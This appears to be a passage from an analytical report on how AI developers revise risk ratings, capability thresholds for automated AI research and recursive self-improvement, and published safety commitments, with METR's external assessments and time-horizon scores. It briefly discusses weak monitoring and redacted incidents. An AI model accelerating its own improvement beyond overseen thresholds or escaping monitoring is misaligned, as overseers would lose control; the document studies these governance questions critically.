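Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mythos 5 had made a similar criticism in its own review, writing that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published an abstract version. Each redaction may have a good security reason, but if the withheld material is on balance less favorable than the rest, the public version will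 be too reassuring even if every sentence in it is accurate. A developer could guard against this by asking its reviewers to state whether the redactions together make the risk look lower.

METR reached a similar verdict on automated research in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk in July was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February, and Mowshowitz gives the August rating as "low", held with less confidence than before. If both ratings are worded strictly, a second rating rose in August and hardly anyone noticed. It is hard to be certain, because Anthropic used "low" loosely in February.

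### Ratings at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google rate risk differently from Anthropic. Each assesses individual models against the thresholds in its framework. A new model gets its own classification, and the old model keeps the one it had. Neither company has a running company-wide estimate that it might have to revise from "very low" to "low".

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). It classified the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. This announcement was starker than Anthropic's a week later, and it came with a definite consequence, the partial pause. The pause may have set OpenAI back only modestly, though, since Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*,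 described Astra that same month as still on track for a wide release.

But the Astra classification was a first finding about a new model, so it revised no earlier claim. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI had judged its previous models correctly. OpenAI's September correction to Astra's system card concerned scores on a health benchmark, not a risk classification.

When a company rates one model at a time, readers know exactly what each rating refers to. With Anthropic's reports, they have to work out whether a change in the rating reflects a new model or a revised judgment about an old one. But when each model is rated separately, there is no obvious place to report an error in an old classification. If OpenAI or Google found that a safeguard had been off for months on a model they had since replaced, they could reopen the old assessment, but they would have no regular report where readers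 would expect to find the result. A short section in each new system card, re-rating the previous model based on current knowledge, would give them a place to publish it.

Anthropic says it disclosed its safeguard failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. In August, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some rivals may have looked and found nothing. Until they say what they checked, readers should not assume they have a better record just because Anthropic has published failures and they have not.

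## Redefining a capability threshold as models approach it

A developer can report every rating honestly and still change its consequences by moving the threshold that triggers more safeguards. Sometimes it should, because people who write a threshold years before any model comes near it are guessing what the dangerous ability will look like, and they have no real case to test the wording on. The gaps show up when a model gets close and someone has to decide whether a particular result counts. By then, crossing the threshold could also bring the developer a delay, new safeguards or unwelcome scrutiny, so its motive to rewrite the threshold is strongest when its reasons for doing so are also best.

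The threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's scaling policy is a well-documented example. It addresses the fear that AI systems could speed up their own improvement (recursive self-improvement) until every other danger in the policy arrives faster than anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic has reworked this part of the policy in five of its eight revisions.

### From autonomy to research speed

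Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A model that reached it automatically needed a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompted only more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided that abilities at that level didn't call for ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added the policy's first threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

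Anthropic's testing had already departed from the 2023 policy. Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test, although one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first. It also had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy specified. Version 2.0 removed the margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet say with confidence how large it should be, and instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, since it could hardly make that case without knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold.

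Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, split the AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them.

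It soon became hard to tell whether models had reached the lower level. In November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments appear in *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's models were close to the maximum score on all its AI research tests. The heaviest users of its latest model reported a median twofold speedup. He suspected that these users were exaggerating, but saw very little evidence that ruled out a dramatic acceleration soon. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

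### Three rewrites in five months

Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer had the lower level. The remaining threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had a partial defense. It had already promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was doing much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Still, the lower threshold, which Anthropic had until February, gave an earlier warning, and the current policy has no replacement for it. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards.

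Crossing the remaining threshold still triggers requirements, even though version 3.0 also dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic must then get a full external review of any risk report it significantly redacts. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their safety or delay until it can match it.

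In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. Anthropic played this down in its public notice but acknowledged in the changelog that it "involves some substantive changes". That month, people were already discussing Anthropic's estimate that its new Mythos model made employees four times as productive. On the productivity reading, that would have been twice the threshold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that the gain was really as good as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock.

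In version 3.4, on July 8, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if the usual sources of progress slowed down and AI only made up the difference, even if the overall pace was twice what it would be without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue instead of accelerating.

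That is reasonable as long as the opposing force lasts. If a chip shortage had slowed progress, for example, the pace could jump as soon as the chips arrived. AI would already have been doubling the company's progress for months, and the company would have had no warning from the threshold.

### What doubling the rate means

Anthropic illustrates double the rate of progress with a hypothetical normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase in effective scale. A company moving at double the rate would make two normal years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace, because log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.32.

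The bar is even higher if AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips. Computing power would then still triple, leaving algorithms to provide a 27-fold improvement (81 ÷ 3). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure of 2.5 to 3.

Cotra then estimates, though with great uncertainty, that the researchers themselves would have to be about ten times faster. They need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labor alone gives diminishing returns. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that speed takes nine times the labor. Cotra adds that researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they move faster.

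Under the same model, the clarification in April made a large difference to the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two) and overall progress by only about 1.2. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore require twice the labor, while a threshold of doubled overall progress would require about nine times as much. Anthropic chose the second reading, which is more natural because the original wording was about AI progress.

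### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

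The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the factor had been 1.2. Readers could not tell that the company was very close to its own threshold and unsure which side it was on.

METR published two documents about this on November 5. In its review of the research section, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the pace of progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.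 METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other analyses, including different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

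Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. After considering all the evidence, including some that METR could not publish, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

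*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. This limitation also affects the threshold, because Anthropic's definition refers to aggregate capabilities, while a benchmark index covers only those someone has found a way to score.

### Had the models crossed?

METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't settle this, because METR used a different baseline from the one in the policy. Under version 3.4, the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic.

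Measuring against the pace without AI also lowers the figure. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed 0.72 of that 0.9 increase. The pace without AI would be 1.18, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6. The table compares the possible readings. The 20% in the second row is invented, because the public evidence doesn't show how fast Anthropic's best earlier stretch was.

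| What is compared | Factor | At least double? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | Almost |
| Recent progress with Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch, if that was 20% above the average | 1.6 | No |
| Recent progress with progress without AI, if AI explains 80% of the increase | 1.6 | No |
| Recent progress with earlier progress, using all developers' models | 1.4 | No |
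| Researchers' productivity with and without AI, by their own estimate | 12 | Yes |

The last row is the reading that Anthropic ruled out in April. Its figure comes from informal emoji polls of employees, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The other rows are uncertain too. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the factors in the second and third rows would both exceed two.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She summarizes the test as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The policy's wording gives her some support, since Anthropic asks only whether it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, which would be odd if AI had to account for all of it. But the comparison with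 the rate expected without AI does seem to require AI to account for the whole doubling. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February, and careful readers can still disagree about which number it refers to.

The threshold covers expected progress as well as observed progress. Cotra quotes Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company states that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The wording matters because Anthropic would already have met the threshold if it expected to double its pace, rather than only thinking that it might.

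The policy also leaves open how sure Anthropic has to be. The 2024 rule required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds: full automation of its research staff or dramatic acceleration. A central estimate just below two with a wide margin of error would have failed the 2024 test, but it can count as no crossing under the current rule. This shift in the burden of proof may matter more than any change to the definition, and it attracted less discussion.

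### Redacted evidence

Outsiders can't resolve the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the withheld material was commercially sensitive and might help rival labs speed up.

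The argument has some force, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to faster progress would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much was redacted for each reason. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the dispute.

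Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the study at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. He also shows how far the public evidence lagged behind the private August estimate, which put the acceleration at almost two. Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, and a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added recent unreleased models. These figures may not measure quite the same thing as the private estimate, but someone following the system cards would still have thought that Anthropic was further from the threshold than Anthropic itself did.

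Anthropic must commission an external review of a heavily redacted report only if it has concluded that a model has crossed the research threshold. Outside scrutiny would be most useful while the company is still deciding. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic, to its credit, gave METR access even though the policy didn't require it to. A simple fix would be to require the review whenever Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

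### Other developers

All twelve safety policies that METR compared in *Common Elements*, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have a clause on how the developer will update the policy. The power to redefine a threshold is therefore standard across the industry.

OpenAI and Google have each used a method that makes redefinition less tempting. OpenAI classified its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution, so it did not have to settle the exact meaning of the threshold before release. Google set alert thresholds below its critical ones, which gives its staff time to find faults in a definition before much depends on it. Anthropic has taken OpenAI's approach with chemical and biological weapons. In August it said it was acting as though its models could significantly help people make them, according to a news item carried by the brokerage Webull. It did not do the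 same for automated research, although its private estimate was close to the threshold.

Developers could also give up sole control of the definitions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify that one has been crossed or to compare requirements. It proposes a method for deriving common thresholds based on expected harm in the case of misuse. No company could quietly move a shared threshold before a launch. But a shared threshold would also take longer to correct, which matters because the research threshold has needed frequent correction.

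### Telling a repair from an escape

Version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule it out, and version 3.4 took effect a week before the date that the August report covers. This timing is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than it seems, because an honest developer would often act at the same moments, when the faults become visible. Timing would be more informative if developers fixed in advance when they could reopen a definition. Anthropic did something similar in version 2.1, committing to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

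The direction of the changes is also suggestive.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy trigger becomes a checkpoint, and Anthropic adds a research threshold | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Research threshold splits into two levels | Mixed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Entry-level threshold goes | Harder to cross |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Progress" means capabilities, not productivity | Harder to cross on one reading |
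| 3.4, July 2026 | A steady overall pace doesn't count | Harder to cross on one reading |

All three changes in 2026 made the threshold harder to cross, or left it where it was for readers who already interpreted it as Anthropic did. A threshold that is too low causes trouble as soon as a harmless model reaches it, whereas one that is too high causes none until a dangerous model fails to reach it. Even a scrupulous developer will therefore mostly find reasons to raise its thresholds, unless it deliberately looks for ones that are too high. METR did some of this checking in May, when it objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked large accelerations short of full automation.

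Readers can also test the developer's reason for changing a threshold. They can test Anthropic's explanation for version 3.4 because Anthropic describes a specific case, decides it and gives an argument that others can attack. Its explanation for changing the threshold on novel weapons in version 3.3, "to better track the threat model of concern", would fit almost any change. Readers could at least compare the old and new wording, since Anthropic posted a marked-up copy. Its policy page lists such copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, where this threshold changed most.

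The result under the old wording is the best evidence of whether a developer is repairing a definition or escaping it. A developer that is repairing a definition loses little by publishing both results, while one that is escaping it has to hide the old result or explain it away. In August, Anthropic went part of the way toward publishing both. It gave the new threshold its own section near the start of the report, and its claim about a factor of two concerned how much AI was speeding up research, the comparison that version 3.4 had just made insufficient on its own. Readers could therefore learn roughly where the company thought it stood on the earlier reading, but they needed the private estimate to see how close it was.

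Mowshowitz would like labs to go beyond disclosure and honor their thresholds even when a model that technically crosses one seems harmless. He expects any frontier lab in that position to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. A workable way to honor a threshold while revising it would be to judge the current model by the old wording and apply the new wording only to the next one. The developer would sometimes adopt safeguards it didn't need, as Anthropic might have done if it had kept the 2023 autonomy trigger. But it could correct a bad definition without the change benefiting the model it was about to release.

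## Withdrawing a published commitment

A developer that redefines a threshold can still say it is keeping its promise, but sometimes a developer withdraws the promise itself. Suppose a company forecasts that its next model will be harmless and promises to stop work if it isn't. If tests later show that the model is dangerous, the company should change its forecast at once. But the results don't excuse it from the promise, which it made for exactly this situation.

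People also act on promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. An engineer who turned down a rival's offer because of a promise can't get that offer back if the company later withdraws the promise. The company therefore has to show more than a change in circumstances. It should show either that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change or that keeping the promise would now do more harm than good. It also owes something to the people who relied on the promise.

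### The case for and against binding promises

A company that makes a binding commitment does so before it knows what it will have to give up. In 2023 a pause was hypothetical, but by 2026 a company that paused could lose its place among the leaders. A public pledge also makes it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and GovAI adds that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously.

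Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first scaling policies and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, came to favor flexibility. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. A bad one takes effort away from work that would reduce more risk, and staff who find it unreasonable may follow its letter rather than its spirit. For example, Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on preventing model theft, and he worries that it neglected many duller security improvements as a result.

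His own evidence also supports commitments. He believes Anthropic would not have built such robust filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons without something like its policy, because the work needed help from teams across the company that had other priorities. He credits the public goal and leadership's support for it more than the threat of a pause. But Anthropic had both the goal and the threat at the time, so it is hard to tell which one led to the filters.

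### The pause commitment and its exception

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would have to pause.

Anthropic's RSP always allowed an exception to its restrictions, which Anthropic widened in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from that month, quotes both versions. In 2023, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward an imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version added a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the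 US government to act.

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed both the commitment and the footnote. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it promises to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, but now only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

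Anthropic justifies this mainly by pointing to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the latest models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and two careless rivals add 2 points each, for a total of 5. Pausing removes the careful developer's 1 point, but its customers and researchers may move to the rivals. If the move adds a quarter of a point to each rival's risk, the total falls to 4.5. If it adds three quarters of a point to each, the total rises to 5.5.

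The argument therefore depends on how much a pause would strengthen careless rivals. Anthropic gives no estimate of this in the policy, and says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had foreseen the problem sixteen months earlier, when it wrote the footnote.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says the old policy committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This leaves out the old policy's footnote, which allowed an exception. If the old promise was unconditional, dropping it was a very large withdrawal. If it was conditional, Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when it applied.

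### Karnofsky's account of the incentives

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the future safeguards alone. These reasons make the rewrite sound like an update in response to events. Karnofsky describes something closer to a correction. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 because the policy was badly designed.

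He thinks the policy distorted Anthropic's assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models weren't capable enough to cross one, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his account is a reason to put less weight on its earlier findings that its models were below those thresholds.

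Later events fit his account. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under the old policy, such a finding would have had much more serious consequences for the company. But companies also face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the policy rewrite may not be why Anthropic was candid.

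Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing it would still have had the same consequence, but the people who would suffer from that consequence would not have made the decision. This would have been difficult in 2026, since Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations even for reviewing its risk reports.

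### Why GovAI became more positive

GovAI's researchers were initially rather negative about the rewrite, mostly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also reported that some people had lost trust in the company's promises. Anthropic had let readers believe the pause commitment was binding and had not corrected them, a criticism Karnofsky largely accepts. Companies that had modeled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken their own without offering anything in return.

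GovAI became more positive about the withdrawal after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and either pause, which would mean falling behind, or use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer new measures, which GovAI thought was best. GovAI valued the risk reports, especially their coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company had kept all its existing safeguards. GovAI had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

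This is a good argument about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it doesn't excuse the company for letting people rely on the commitment for more than two years. The temptation in the second option also remains, because Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from everyone else's. But if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

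GovAI thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should push harder for regulation, and the company has since done so. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and in November Amodei outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. GovAI also suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals, which would have been an easier promise to keep than a pause.

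### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI also allows for rivals with weaker safeguards. The table compares the clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with Anthropic's.

| Policy | Starting point | What can change it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Full safeguards | An extreme emergency | Consult governments and, where possible, explain publicly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
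| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | A rival releases or develops a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Add no meaningful risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Safeguards it can achieve alone | A clear lead, or rivals that can all show strong safety | Delay until it can make a strong safety case or match the rivals |

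Similarly, Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, since OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and can't wait until afterward to admit the change. But if the rival has hardly any safeguards, having to stay more protective than the rival limits OpenAI very little. Anthropic's current clauses can only strengthen its safeguards, though if every developer adopted them, each could wait for the others to move first. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at a comparable cost, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay a model while it does so.

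Of the two clauses that can force a delay, one applies to a company with a clear lead and the other applies when all the leading developers are safe. Neither covers a close race in which some rivals are careless, which is the situation behind Anthropic's collective action argument. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So even though Anthropic has met the research threshold, it isn't clear that either clause has taken effect.

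Anthropic nevertheless delayed the first major stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said the main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In its current policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no clause requires it.

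A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but nobody could have counted on this delay. It may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems to have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, which came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a kind of pause commitment, but it has no threshold, and only Anthropic can say when it applies. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so it had not yet written any of this into its rules.

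### Smaller promises

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that thresholds don't naturally come grouped in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog records both changes. On its public update page, Anthropic mentions only the new promise.

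On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be right, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened after Anthropic wrote the standard in 2024. Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees, and he thinks covering them would have been unrealistic in the time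 available. This suggests that Anthropic may have changed the standard partly because it couldn't comply.

Anthropic was more open about its failures of October 2024. It disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy: the late evaluations, the replaced autonomy tasks, the missing safety margin, and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step.

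Anthropic said there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed this, because the company's previous evaluation report had said it expected a substantial underestimate. An Anthropic employee replied that the underestimate had been significant, but that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. This was a better explanation than the official one. The critique had also accused Anthropic of misdescribing the autonomy threshold, but withdrew the charge after another reader checked the wording, and kept the original charge in a footnote.

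Anthropic responded to three of the four failures by changing or clarifying its policy, and changed its practice only for the other one, which involved testing techniques. The new rules may have been better, but a company that reports a breach and relaxes the rule at the same time gets credit for honesty while making similar conduct less likely to count as a breach in future. Still, Anthropic could have kept quiet. Even under its current policy, it must tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public.

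### Who can lower a goal

Anthropic currently has a rule against lowering its safety goals simply because it can't achieve them. The rule is meant to help get work done that competes with commercial priorities. It has an obvious gap, since Anthropic may still change a goal because its understanding of the risks has improved. By the time a company misses a goal, it will almost always have learned something it could cite as a reason to change it.

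The public record offers better protection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of former goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. It expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 1, 2027, and reported success on October 6. Stating its confidence made the goal a forecast as well as a promise, so over many goals readers could check how often Anthropic achieves those it is moderately confident about. The rule itself matters only when Anthropic misses a goal, and the changes it announced in April and October followed goals it had completed.

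The board-approval requirement doesn't cover the Roadmap's goals. The board can approve a policy change without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. The Trust therefore has more control over who reviews a risk report than over whether Anthropic keeps a commitment.

The 2024 policy also required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect. Anthropic can now publish them the day they take effect, as it did with version 3.0. A month's notice before weakening a promise, except in an emergency, would give employees and regulators time to object.

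### Which withdrawals Anthropic handled well

| Withdrawal | Announced | Explained | Compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the next level's tests in advance, March 2025 | In the changelog only | Briefly | Partly, by a promise to reconsider all thresholds |
| Security against more types of insider, May 2025 | Yes, as a "minor revision" | Yes | No |
| The general commitment to pause, February 2026 | Yes, but indirectly | At length | Partly, by risk reports and public goals |
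| Unredacted risk reports for all regular staff, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, by a minimally redacted version |

The third row needs qualifying because Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't contain the word "pause". Readers had to infer what Anthropic had removed from the policy using the announcement's remarks about unilateral commitments, or read Karnofsky's personal post, where he calls the removal the biggest change. Voters in the experiments forgave politicians more when they explained a change of position, but an explanation is of limited use to people who don't know what has changed.

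The risk reports also differ in kind from the pause commitment they are meant to make up for, because they describe what Anthropic is doing but don't limit what it can do. This information is valuable to researchers and regulators, but less so to someone who joined the company because it had promised to pause.

Anthropic can also revise the measures that compensate for a withdrawn commitment. It strengthened them in April 2026 by letting the Trust request external reviews, then weakened them in July. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic had promised all regular staff the unredacted risk reports and relied on them to object if the public version left out too much. It now promises the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. In the same revision, it promised to disclose when it redacts something from the public version, which it was already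 doing.

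## When evaluators and forecasters revise their own numbers

A developer that loses credibility over a broken promise still has models to sell, but an outside evaluator such as METR has no product and no power over the companies it studies, so its influence depends almost entirely on whether people believe its measurements. It also can't control who repeats its numbers, and some people keep quoting old figures long after METR has replaced them.

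### One model, four scores

METR's best-known number is the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR has each model attempt more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

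chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The tasks, the software the model works in and the choice of curve can each change h, even when the model stays the same. In January 2026, while replacing both its tasks and its software, METR (2026) measured OpenAI's o3 model with all four combinations of old and new tasks and software.

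| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

On the old tasks, o3's measured time horizon fell by a sixth when METR switched software. METR thinks the old setup, including its prompts, got slightly better performance from o3. On the new tasks, the switch made almost no difference. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might conclude that o3 had improved by a quarter.

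### Version 1.1 of the time horizon

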